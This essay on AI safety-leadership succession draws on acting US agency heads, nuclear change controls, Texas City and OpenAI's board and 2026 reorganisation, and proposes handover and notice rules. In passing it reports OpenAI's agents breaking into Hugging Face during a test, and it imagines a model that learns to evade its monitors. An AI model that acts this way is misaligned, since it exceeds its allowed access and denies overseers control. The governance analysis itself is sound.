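A group should have members with mixed backgrounds. At least one should never have worked for a developer, and no single developer should supply a majority. When one person holds the post, financial ties deserve stricter rules than past employment, because an overseer can end a financial tie by selling her shares but keeps what she learned in earlier jobs. A developer could pay its safety leader entirely in cash, or in shares that she receives on fixed dates and cannot sell for several years. She would then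 have less financial stake in the timing of a particular launch.

### Acting leaders and agency performance

Most research on acting leaders concerns the US government, where they are common. Between 1981 and 2020, the country had 171 confirmed cabinet secretaries and 147 acting ones. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor at Stanford University, assembled data on acting department heads from Ronald Reagan's presidency to Donald Trump's third year. *Actings* (O'Connell, 2020) reported that Trump had relied on them significantly more than earlier presidents. According to TIME, she found that acting officials have less influence within their agencies and more difficulty enacting policies. But she has also argued that they keep government stable during crises and transitions.

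O'Connell's counts show how often government relies on acting leaders, but not how well agencies perform under them. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) used a 2020 survey in which senior federal officials rated their own agencies' performance from 1 to 5. Piper and Lewis compared the average ratings for 77 agencies with how long each had lacked a Senate-confirmed head under Trump. Agencies with vacancies of three to four years scored roughly half a point lower, or about one standard deviation, than those with consistent confirmed leadership.

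Officials may rate their own agencies too generously, so Richardson and colleagues used officials' ratings of other agencies, mainly ones they worked with, from the same survey. The main analysis covered 125 agencies. Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.14 to 0.17 points lower, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The harm was greatest early in a vacancy. For agencies led directly by a presidential appointee, the estimated change in rating after *m* vacant months was:

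−0.037*m* + 0.0005*m*²

By this formula, the loss is about 0.37 points in the first vacant year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Eventually, staff and outside partners may start treating the acting head as the real one.

The same analysis found slightly higher ratings at agencies where more people had held the top job, when comparing agencies with equally long vacancies. The researchers included the number of leaders only to isolate the effect of vacancies, so this is weak evidence that turnover helps. But it is a reason to measure turnover and vacancies separately. In Trump's first term, for example, four people served as secretary of veterans affairs, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had one acting leader and no confirmed head for the whole term.

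Neither performance study proves that vacancies cause poor performance, because a troubled agency may struggle to attract a leader. Richardson and colleagues did account for staff skills under the previous president, political leanings and presidential priorities. Both studies also rely on the same survey, which was conducted during one unusual presidency and completed by only 9% of the officials contacted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate surveys would be.

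### Why acting leaders defer hard decisions

Kathleen McGettigan's experience shows how a capable acting leader can leave a serious problem alone. She was a long-serving official who ran the US government's personnel office for about five months in 2021. The office had a backlog of retirement claims because its staff processed them by hand in a disused limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Automating the work would have taken years and required help from hundreds of agencies. Richardson and colleagues point out that McGettigan could not have finished it, and that her successor might have chosen a different solution. Her staff had little reason to work hard on a plan that could soon be dropped, and other agencies had little reason to commit money to it.

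Acting heads in Piper and Lewis's data served for 10 to 11 months on average, and most commonly for about three. Confirmed heads served for 21 to 22 months. By this standard, OpenAI's permanent safety leaders seem to have had short tenures. Engineers may be reluctant to rebuild their tests for the current head of preparedness if they expect a new one next year.

An acting leader may also have another full-time job. Arvind Raman, for instance, runs both the US testing centre and its parent agency. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Vacancies Guide* (2024) warns that holding two jobs may divide an acting leader's attention.

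Unlike clearing the retirement backlog, deciding whether to release a model takes weeks, so an acting safety leader can usually finish it. If she puts the decision off, the rest of the company continues its work, and where launches go ahead unless somebody objects, her delay amounts to approving the model. A testing centre that publishes only what its director approves publishes nothing while an acting director defers.

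A good argument against the claim that acting leaders do worse is that the acting head is often a career official who knows the agency better than a political appointee would. Piper and Lewis cite earlier research in which programmes run by career managers outperformed similar ones run by appointees, but those managers held their jobs permanently. The research is therefore a reason to give an able deputy the post permanently rather than have her fill it temporarily. Richardson and colleagues similarly suggest that some persistently vacant posts might work better as permanent career jobs.

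The case for having an internal deputy fill a vacancy is strong in AI because the deputy may be the only person who understands the current tests. It is weaker when the deputy's next job depends on the executives whose releases she reviews. A career civil servant can return to her old position with some legal protection, which an employee of an AI developer usually lacks.

### A minimum succession plan

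Every safety post should have a named deputy who takes over on the first day of a vacancy. The deputy should receive the leader's full powers, including access to unreleased models, the right to recommend against a launch and a direct route to the board's safety committee. The committee should approve the deputy in advance, so that executives can't respond to a dispute by choosing an acting leader who will drop it.

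The deputy may want the permanent job and so have a reason to please whoever decides. US law generally bars a president's nominee for a vacant post from filling it temporarily, with an exception for some experienced deputies. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that in November 2026 Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, therefore became an adviser to the office while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ran it temporarily. A similar ban at an AI developer would often exclude the best candidate. It is better to let the deputy apply and have the committee make the final choice.

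The plan also needs a deadline for the permanent appointment. Ninety days is realistic, since OpenAI filled the preparedness post within about two months of advertising it. Federal law normally lets an acting official serve for 210 days, with extensions. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release two major models in that time.

If the post has not been filled after 90 days, every major release should need the committee's approval until it is. Executives would then have a reason to finish the search, and could not avoid the committee's consent by keeping an acting leader indefinitely. If the deputy automatically became permanent at the deadline instead, executives who found her agreeable could secure her appointment by waiting.

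Finally, the plan should state which decisions the acting leader can make and which must wait.

| Decision during a vacancy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Delay a release or add a safeguard | The acting leader decides at once |
| Recommend releasing a model similar to earlier ones | The acting leader decides and records her reasons |
| Recommend releasing a model that may have reached a new level of risk | The acting leader advises; the board committee must approve |
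| Weaken a threshold, drop a required test or close a safety team | Wait for the permanent leader |
| Start a long project, such as a new set of tests | Go ahead if the committee guarantees the budget beyond the vacancy |

The table makes it easier to add a safeguard than to remove one, because a permanent leader can lift an unnecessary safeguard but cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. However, a nervous acting leader could delay a harmless model for weeks, so the committee should review any delay longer than 14 days.

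The rule on long projects addresses McGettigan's problem. Staff can work on new tests with some confidence if they know the funding will continue after the acting leader leaves, although her successor may still change the design.

A small team may lose its leader and deputy at the same time, particularly if both disagree with the company or a competitor hires them both. The plan should therefore name a second deputy, and the committee should check every few months that both deputies are still at the company and willing to serve.

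## Handing over a safety post

A deputy who takes over on the first day of a vacancy may have all the powers she needs but not know which of her predecessor's approvals were close calls. British nuclear operators have a detailed procedure for this kind of problem because their regulator expects them to assess some staff changes in advance, much as they would a new pump.

### How a nuclear operator assesses a change

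The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a standard set of conditions to every British nuclear site licence. Condition 36 requires the operator to keep enough staff and money to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. ONR can order an operator to halt such a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume. According to ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for its inspectors, the controls also cover changes to the board and the executive team.

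The operator first defines a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts, staff numbers and skills it needs to manage safety. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, recommends describing a fully capable organisation rather than the bare minimum. The operator then compares this baseline with its current staff. In the guide's worked example, the only safety manager is about to retire and has no successor, while four people do policy work that needs only one, so a count of total staff would miss the problem. ONR also tells inspectors to check that the people in post can do their jobs to the required standard.

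Managers who propose a change grade it by how much harm could follow if they planned or carried it out badly. They have to ignore any precautions they intend to take, because otherwise a confident manager could put almost any change in the lowest category by promising a thorough handover. The table summarises the example categories in ONR's *Organisational change* (2024).

| Category | Possible effect on safety | Example | What the operator does |
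|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, on and off the site | Outsourcing a safety function on a large scale | Waits for ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Significant, across much of a site | Transferring key safety responsibilities | Tells ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and waits if ONR wants to review the change |
| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | Making a small cut to a team | Records the change for ONR to sample |
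| 4 | Negligible | Moving staff when a project ends | Records the change for ONR to sample |

Borderline cases go in the higher category. Operators must also avoid "salami slicing", which means dividing a large change into small ones that each look harmless.

Replacing one qualified person with another in the same job doesn't normally trigger this procedure, unless several changes affect the same area or the replacement also changes who is responsible for what. ONR warns against downgrading a head of safety who sits on the board or executive team, because the board then loses independent and authoritative advice.

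A qualified person who has no part in the change then challenges the grade. The most serious proposals also go to the site's nuclear safety committee. ONR cautions operators not to assume that seniority makes managers competent to assess a change. It also advises consulting the people whose jobs will change, since they may be the only ones who know what the work involves. Some operators hold a workshop under an independent chair, where representatives of each affected group work through a list of keywords and record what could go wrong, why, and how to prevent it.

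The operator's plan next lists what staff must finish before the change starts, such as training a successor or having her shadow the current post-holder. The plan can include hold points, where work stops until someone confirms that the previous stage went well. The operator should also track early signs of trouble, such as overtime and overdue maintenance, because accidents come too late to be a useful warning. If the change could cause serious harm, the operator may need to be able to reverse it for a while. A temporary arrangement needs an end date and a plan for what follows it.

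After the change, the operator checks whether it happened as planned and achieved its purpose. The operator also reviews all its recent changes together, because individually harmless changes can gradually weaken the organisation.

International guidance makes the same comparison with engineering. *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18, 2003), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), argues that organisational changes need controls similar to those for engineering changes. The group wrote for directors and senior executives as well as regulators, because directors and executives make most of the decisions about such changes. In a separate set of questions, the IAEA asks utility executives to consider how several changes in one area add up, and whether they have arranged an outside review once a change is complete.

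The comparison is limited because nobody can fully test a new leader's judgement in advance, the way engineers can test a pump before they install it. The guidance also draws on regulators' and operators' experience rather than on trials, so it can't show how many accidents the procedure prevents. The best evidence that skipping the procedure can do harm comes from accident inquiries.

### Nine managers at Texas City

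On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled while staff were restarting a unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites a separate panel's finding that the refinery had gone through nine plant managers since 1997, including five between 2001 and 2003. Weeks before the explosion at the refinery, consultants told its leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time. The consultants thought this turnover made safety very difficult to manage.

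BP also changed who its safety staff reported to. In 2001 it grouped the refinery with four chemical plants and combined their safety departments. Until 2004, the specialists in preventing fires, explosions and leaks did not report directly to the person running the refinery. BP's policy required managers to assess the safety effects of such changes, but they generally only discussed them informally. The CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organisation.

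That conclusion is an expert judgement about a single disaster. Investigators also found budget cuts, poorly maintained instruments and an undersized drum, and they had no comparison group of refineries that had equally high turnover but no explosion. The inquiry is good evidence that turnover made safety harder to manage at Texas City, but weak evidence of how much it raised the risk. A plant manager also resembles an AI developer's chief executive more than its head of safety. The change in reporting line is a closer parallel because an AI developer can also move its safety specialists further from the person who runs the business.

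Texas City also shows why the choice of warning signs matters. Before the explosion, the refinery's rate of recorded injuries was a third of the industry average. A board that checked only this figure after each change of manager would have seen nothing wrong. An AI developer that counted only public incidents could make the same mistake.

### What has to pass across

An AI developer should grade and review every replacement of its head of safety, even if the job description stays the same. Nuclear operators can exempt the replacement of one qualified person with another because a separate licence condition requires everyone whose work may affect safety to be suitably qualified and experienced. A developer's head of safety holds no such qualification, since the field has no settled standard of competence, and is usually the only person in the post.

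As a baseline, a developer can keep a short list of safety duties, such as running each test, interpreting its results and stopping a launch, and name everyone who can perform each one. If only one person can perform a duty, the developer needs to address that before the person resigns.

The handover itself should cover seven things.

| What passes across | What the departing leader records | How the successor checks it |
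|---|---|---|
| Open risk judgements | Her conclusion, her doubts and what would change her mind | Explains the judgement to a reviewer without her predecessor in the room |
| Unmet safeguards | Each unfinished safeguard, who is responsible for it and when it is due | Asks that person for proof of progress |
| Promises to governments and evaluators | The exact wording, the date and who made the promise | Confirms the wording with the other party |
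| Dissenting views | Each objection and how the company answered it | Meets the dissenters privately |
| Incident leads | Unexplained model behaviour or access that nobody has resolved | Reads the original logs |
| Access rights | Every system, record and unreleased model the job requires | Logs in to each one before taking over |
| Sign-off authority | What the post-holder can approve, recommend or stop | Gets written confirmation from the chief executive and the board's safety committee |

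The outgoing safety head's doubts are the easiest part of a handover to lose, because official records usually keep only the conclusion. A release document might state that a model is below the threshold for dangerous biological capabilities, while the head of safety may privately be only 70% confident because one of three tests failed to run properly and nobody repeated it. A successor who reads only the document will treat the question as settled, and may approve the next model on that basis.

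Spoken promises are also easy to lose. A departing leader may have promised an outside evaluator access to the next model two weeks before release. If she didn't write this down, her successor could break the promise without knowing it existed.

She may also leave out her own mistakes, deliberately or because she no longer notices them. The deputy and a senior tester should therefore each write their own list of open problems before they see hers. The discussion should start with the items that appear on only one list. A departing leader who expects this comparison has a reason to be candid, like the Argentine loan officers who downgraded weak firms shortly before a successor could expose the problems.

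Passing on dissenting views can put staff at risk, since the new leader might repeat them to executives. Dissenters should decide whether their names go into the record. If they prefer to stay anonymous, the record should still include their argument.

The two leaders should overlap for as long as possible, but only one should hold sign-off authority at any time. If both can approve a safeguard, engineers can take a difficult request to whichever leader is more likely to agree.

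### A resignation 45 days before a release decision

Suppose a head of safety gives 30 days' notice on a Monday, which is day 0. On day 45 the company is due to decide whether to release a model that may have reached a new level of risk. The board's safety committee has already approved her deputy as acting head.

The company first has to grade the change by the harm a failed handover could cause. Here, the deputy could recommend releasing a dangerous model because nobody had told her about a doubt. That would justify the equivalent of Category 2, which in the nuclear industry requires 20 working days' notice. The notice would go to the committee, because an AI developer has no equivalent of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Twenty working days is 28 calendar days, so the company has to notify the committee by day 2 for the notice period to end by the head's last day.

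| Day | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The head resigns, and the chief executive tells the committee and the deputy the same day | The head keeps full authority |
| 2 | The company grades the change and sends the committee a handover plan | An independent reviewer confirms the grade |
| 7 | The head, the deputy and a senior tester compare their lists of open problems | All three sign a combined list |
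| 8–18 | The deputy runs safety meetings and repeats one important test while the head observes | The head still signs every decision |
| 21 | The reviewer questions the deputy alone about the model's main risks | The reviewer confirms that she is ready or lists the gaps |
| 29 | The head gives the committee her written opinion of the model | The head |
| 30 | Authority passes to the deputy at noon, and the company closes the head's access | The head, the deputy and the committee's chair |
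| 39 | The committee decides whether day 45 is still realistic | The committee's chair |
| 45 | The deputy makes her recommendation and the chief executive decides | Both sign, and a release also needs the committee's approval |
| 60 | The reviewer checks for missed promises, lost information and overdue safeguards | The reviewer |

The reviewer questions the deputy on day 21 so that the head still has nine days to fill any gaps. If the reviewer waited until the last day, the company could only accept the gaps or postpone the handover.

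The document the head signs on day 29 should state whether she would release the model on the evidence so far, and which of the remaining results could change her mind. It should be an opinion rather than an approval, because executives could use a conditional approval to overrule a deputy who later disagreed.

The company should delay the decision in any of these cases:

- The deputy still can't explain one of the main risk judgements on day 30.
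- She lacks access or authority that she needs to review the model.
- The departing head advised against release, and nobody has answered her reasons in writing.
- The deputy has had fewer than ten full working days with the complete test results.

The choice of ten working days is a judgement rather than a research finding, but setting the number in advance prevents an argument about it the night before a launch. If all the results are ready by day 30, the deputy has exactly ten full working days before day 45. If the last result arrives on day 38, a Thursday, the decision moves to day 53.

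Executives may want to bring the decision forward to day 29 so that the more experienced person can make the recommendation, but that would remove 16 days of testing and review. She would also be judging a release whose consequences will appear after she has gone, and the bank officers in India seem to have taken less care over loans that fell due after they left. The company could instead pay her to answer the deputy's questions until day 45, without giving her any authority over the decision.

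This wouldn't work if she were leaving for a competitor, since the company might cut off her access on day 0. The deputy would then take over immediately and build the list with the testers. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum accepts that an operator may be unable to approve a change in advance when someone leaves at short notice. The deputy should redo any important judgement if she can't find written reasons for it. The decision could still be made on day 45 if the reviewer found her ready, but a delay would be more likely.

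Under these rules, a head of safety could stall a release by timing her resignation only if the deputy isn't ready, the evidence is late or a serious objection is unanswered. A company that keeps its deputy well informed all year is unlikely to face the first problem, and the other two would be good reasons for delay even if nobody had resigned.

### OpenAI's handover in July 2026

OpenAI's change of safety leadership became public on 10 July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so the attack can't have prompted the change.

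It is much harder to tell whether the change contributed to the attack. The two events may be unrelated despite their close dates, and OpenAI may have designed the test and its safeguards weeks earlier, before anybody changed jobs. Before anyone blames the attack on the change of leadership, an incident report would have to identify a failure caused by the handover, such as an alert sent to someone who had already moved on. It would also need to establish who approved the agents' test environment, who was responsible for monitoring it that weekend, and when the departing head's authority passed to his interim successor.

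The change is still a useful test of the nuclear procedure, which assesses a change by what could go wrong rather than by what did. OpenAI appointed an interim head of safety, created a post above hers and changed who several teams reported to. Its chief futurist and a former chair of its Safety Advisory Group also left that month. A nuclear operator would have to consider these changes together, and would probably put them in Category 2. An operator that gave notice on 10 July could not have made them until 7 August.

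A four-week wait might seem too long at a company that releases models every few months. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that slow changes create stress and extra work for staff, though it also advises questioning deadlines that are too tight. OpenAI could have announced the departure at once and delayed only the new reporting line, so that staff adjusted to one change at a time.

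A review could also test whether the reorganisation worked. OpenAI said it wanted to involve safety staff earlier. According to The Next Web, critics responded that safety teams inside a research organisation have less power to delay or block a product. For launches before and after July 2026, OpenAI could compare how many days before each launch safety staff became involved and whether their advice changed anything. If they joined earlier but changed less, OpenAI would have achieved its aim, but the result would also support the critics' concern.

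### Rules on naming the responsible person

A rule can require a developer to assign a safety duty to a post, name the person who holds the post, or tell someone when that person changes. A developer can do the first without doing the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group without naming its members. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, but this didn't guarantee that outsiders would be told when someone new took the post.

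Even in industries that handle dangerous materials, regulators don't always require companies to report or review a change of safety leader. Under guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a nuclear operator must give notice of a major reorganisation, but not usually when one person simply replaces another. The US workplace safety regulator's standard for hazardous chemical plants requires companies to review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not changes to the people in charge.

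After the Texas City explosion, the CSB recommended extending the American standard to cover reorganisations, budget cuts and changes in staffing or experience. In March 2025, the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* still listed the regulator's response as unacceptable, and the recommendation was the only one of the inquiry's 26 that remained open. Companies can review such changes voluntarily, but in a 2002 survey cited in the CSB's original report, only 44% of chemical companies covered organisational change in their procedures.

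The same distinctions apply to AI rules such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. Anyone checking these rules for accountability should look separately for duties to assign responsibility, to name the person responsible, and to report when that person changes. If a rule contains only the first duty, a regulator could spend the early hours of an emergency trying to reach someone who left months ago.

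A simple notice rule could require a developer to tell its regulator and outside evaluators within two working days of learning that a safety leader will leave or move. The notice would include who will act in her place, from what date, and which release decisions are pending. The developer would also publish the acting leader's name when she takes over. It would not have to explain why the previous leader left, which protects her privacy and avoids a dispute over the reasons.

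The rule should require notice but not the government's consent. ONR can halt a reorganisation at a nuclear site. But a government with a similar power over an AI developer's head of safety could use it to reject a critic or punish a company it disliked, as the White House reportedly did when it objected to Collin Burns.

Notice alone would still have helped in 2025, when outsiders learned three weeks late that OpenAI's head of preparedness had moved to other work.

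## Dismissal, resignation and reorganisation

A regulator learns from a notice of this kind who is leaving and who will act in her place, but rarely whether the company is replacing an overseer or getting rid of one.

### Tests for a suspect change

An outsider can ask five questions about any change in a safety post.

| Question | Suggests an ordinary replacement | Suggests the removal of a check |
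|---|---|---|
| Was the change scheduled? | A published term ran out | The company ended the tenure early and without notice |
| Did the overseers consent? | The board's safety committee approved it beforehand | The committee learned of it afterwards |
| Does the successor keep the same powers and reporting line? | Both are unchanged | She can only advise where her predecessor could object formally, or she reports to someone with a launch to deliver |
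| Was a disputed decision pending? | The leader had no open objections | She had opposed a release that went ahead once she left |
| Did the duties survive? | A named person does each one | Nobody is responsible for some of them, or published test results stop |

These questions are about the post, not how its holder left. A company can take away a safety leader's staff and authority until she resigns, and then truthfully announce that she left voluntarily.

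An outsider should worry more when a successor has weaker powers than when a leader resigns unexpectedly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one leadership change in ten removes a check, and that 90% of those changes are unscheduled, compared with 70% of ordinary ones. Learning that a change was unscheduled then raises the probability that it removed a check only from 10% to 12.5%. If the successor also has weaker powers, which might be true of 60% of changes that remove a check and 15% of ordinary ones, the probability rises to 36%. The calculation treats the two signs as independent, which they often aren't.

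A pending decision is also weak evidence by itself, because a developer that releases a model every few months nearly always has one pending. It counts for more if the leader had taken a side on it. Obsolete noted that OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of the preparedness post in July 2024, days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety. The timing looks bad, but nobody has shown that OpenAI knew the letter was coming or that Madry was in dispute with anyone. Others also took over his duties, with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela heading the team and a colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, running it from day to day.

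### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within a week most of them had lost their seats.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a company to raise money in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control, so that the mission would come before investors' returns. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), which retells Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, begins on 17 November, when Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out.

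Four of the six directors, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had voted to dismiss Altman. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board". At a staff meeting the next day, Sutskever instead linked the decision to the company's mission. Days later, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the reason for the dismissal was still as confusing as it had been on the first day.

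Toner has since told the Wall Street Journal that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of a dispute about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. In an interview for SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the board had not received the information it needed to do its job, and that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she also accused Altman of trying to push her off the board before his dismissal.

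Thezvi's *OpenAI #16* relays a New Yorker report that Sutskever compiled seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence for his fellow directors. Because he was afraid of Altman, he sent them as disappearing messages. The board published none of this material, so staff and investors had to rely on the directors' word.

Altman set up what he called a "government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, where he spent more than 12 hours a day on calls. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever also signed. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner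 later said a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her.

Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Altman regained his board seat in 2024.

Formal power to dismiss someone is of little use when the people who hold it are easier to replace than the person they oversee. *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (Infobae, 2026) reported that Altman held no shares in OpenAI, a choice he now calls a mistake because it confused people. He won even without ownership because he was harder to replace than the directors were. Finding new directors took days, while keeping Altman out could have led nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff to leave.

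The directors' failure to remove Altman is little guide to whether they were right, because staff and investors chose sides before anyone had shown them the evidence. Two objections bear on whether the dismissal deserved to succeed. One is that the directors were wrong. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the company had not needed to fire Altman. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley replied that OpenAI had neither explained how the firm reached this conclusion nor shared its report, even inside the company. The other objection is that the directors may have been right about Altman but were badly prepared, since they appointed Murati as interim chief executive and then replaced her within three days.

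Altman attributes the staff's support to their shared belief in OpenAI's mission. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employee shares. Their letter can't show how much each motive mattered.

The change of directors also shows a limit of the five tests. Someone who checked only the rules would have found nothing wrong, because the new board had the same duties as the old one and the same legal power to dismiss the chief executive. But people had changed their estimate of what would happen if a board used that power again.

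Before a board votes to dismiss a chief executive, it needs a written case that an outside lawyer has checked and an interim chief executive who has agreed to stay for several months. It also needs to know which senior staff will support the decision in public. At OpenAI, Murati had complained privately about Altman, but she did not publicly support his dismissal. The company did still have the "deep bench of technical leaders" that an analyst described to Fortune (2023) the day after the dismissal, but most of those leaders sided with Altman.

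In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that she would of course vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she answered that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people and more points of view (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026)). Her own case suggests that a larger board would also need support that the chief executive can't take away, such as a regulator who would ask questions if all the directors left at once.

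### Merging safety with research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Three of the five tests are inconclusive. OpenAI published no schedule for the change, but few companies schedule reorganisations. It hasn't said whether the board's safety committee approved the change. ETV Bharat reported in mid-August that GPT-5.6 had come out five weeks earlier, so a significant decision was pending or had just been made at the time of the change, but there is no public sign that Heidecke opposed the release.

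The safety duties seem to have survived, although reports differ on whether the Preparedness team did. The reporting line is the clearest warning sign. Aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, reports to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Jain's objections therefore have to pass through two executives who are also responsible for research before they reach Altman, unless she can go around them.

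That justifies asking OpenAI questions, but it doesn't show that the company removed a check. The first question should be whether Jain can take an objection directly to the board's safety committee.

Chen defends the merger by arguing that safety staff should influence a model from the start instead of inspecting it just before launch. This argument is good but incomplete. If safety staff notice in the second week of training that a model has learned to evade its monitors, a researcher can change the tasks or the rewards, but if they notice in the last week, OpenAI may have to repeat months of training. OpenAI's explanation of the summer's incidents partly supports Chen. According to Kommersant, a spokesperson in September blamed them on inadequate measures for spotting misaligned behaviour and on models that improved faster than expected.

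Critics cited by The Next Web fear that safety staff will lose their leverage over launches. Under separate management, the heads of research and safety would each put their case to the chief executive. After a merger, one executive can settle the question before it reaches anyone else. Glaese used to lead alignment work, so she may well settle it in favour of safety. But her successor may have a different background, and nobody outside the department would see the difference.

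OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence in the company's favour. Toner, who has little reason to flatter OpenAI, called it a good decision in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). It shows that OpenAI could still delay a model after the merger. But the decision followed a summer of break-ins by the company's agents, while politicians and reporters were watching closely. Critics worry about what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny, with a competitor about to launch.

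If safety staff object to releases less often, it could be because they now fix problems earlier, as Chen hopes, or because they have given up objecting. Counting objections therefore would not settle the argument. Telling the two explanations apart also requires knowing how many serious faults outside assessors find in models that OpenAI considers ready.

| Objections by safety staff | Serious faults that outsiders find | Most likely explanation |
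|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Safety staff fix problems earlier, as OpenAI predicted |
| Fall | Stay level or rise | Staff have lost the power or the will to object, as critics feared |
| Stay level or rise | Fall | Safety staff gained influence and kept their independence |
| Stay level or rise | Stay level or rise | The merger made little difference, or models became harder to make safe |

The comparison would need at least several releases on each side of July 2026, and assessors who looked equally hard at all of them.

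The assessors OpenAI admitted in November are poorly placed to collect this evidence. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

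Apollo's terms for publishing are better. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't, however, publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. If a safety researcher told Apollo that her objections no longer reached the board, that would be important evidence here, but readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

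A developer can combine the two designs by placing most safety staff inside research and keeping a small review group that reports to the board. The reviewers would know less about each model than the staff who helped train it, but they wouldn't be judging their own work.

### For-cause removal

Under a for-cause rule, anyone dismissing an overseer must show grounds from a stated list. For members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, the grounds were "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", which did not include disagreement. When President Donald Trump fired commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, he gave her none of these reasons. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her service was inconsistent with his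 administration's priorities.

For-cause rules exist to prevent overseers from being dismissed for disagreeing. An overseer who can lose her job this way has to weigh that risk each time she disagrees. The rules let a safety leader advise against a launch and still expect to keep her job.

Protection against dismissal also protects leaders who are merely poor at the job. A head of preparedness hasn't neglected her duty if her knowledge is two years out of date, if she blocks harmless models out of excessive caution, or if she misses problems despite working hard. If the company realises after a year that it chose badly, it has to keep her for three more years of a four-year term, but only one more year of a two-year term. Stronger protection against dismissal should therefore go with shorter terms.

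Another approach is to change who can dismiss her. The chief executive could propose dismissal, but only the board's safety committee could carry it out, for any reason it was willing to put in writing and send to the regulator. The committee could then replace a weak leader without proving misconduct, and the executive whose plans she had opposed couldn't dismiss her alone.

#### Trump v. Slaughter

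In the United States, Congress can no longer protect FTC commissioners from being dismissed without cause, and probably can't protect the heads of similar agencies either. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the president's power to remove commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Court found that the FTC exercises this power because it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

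The court made an exception on the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, upholding for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

The decision means Congress may have to choose between giving an AI commission power over developers and protecting its members from dismissal. A commission that could order a developer to delay a model would be using executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to protection, but even that claim is uncertain because the court didn't define the limits of executive power.

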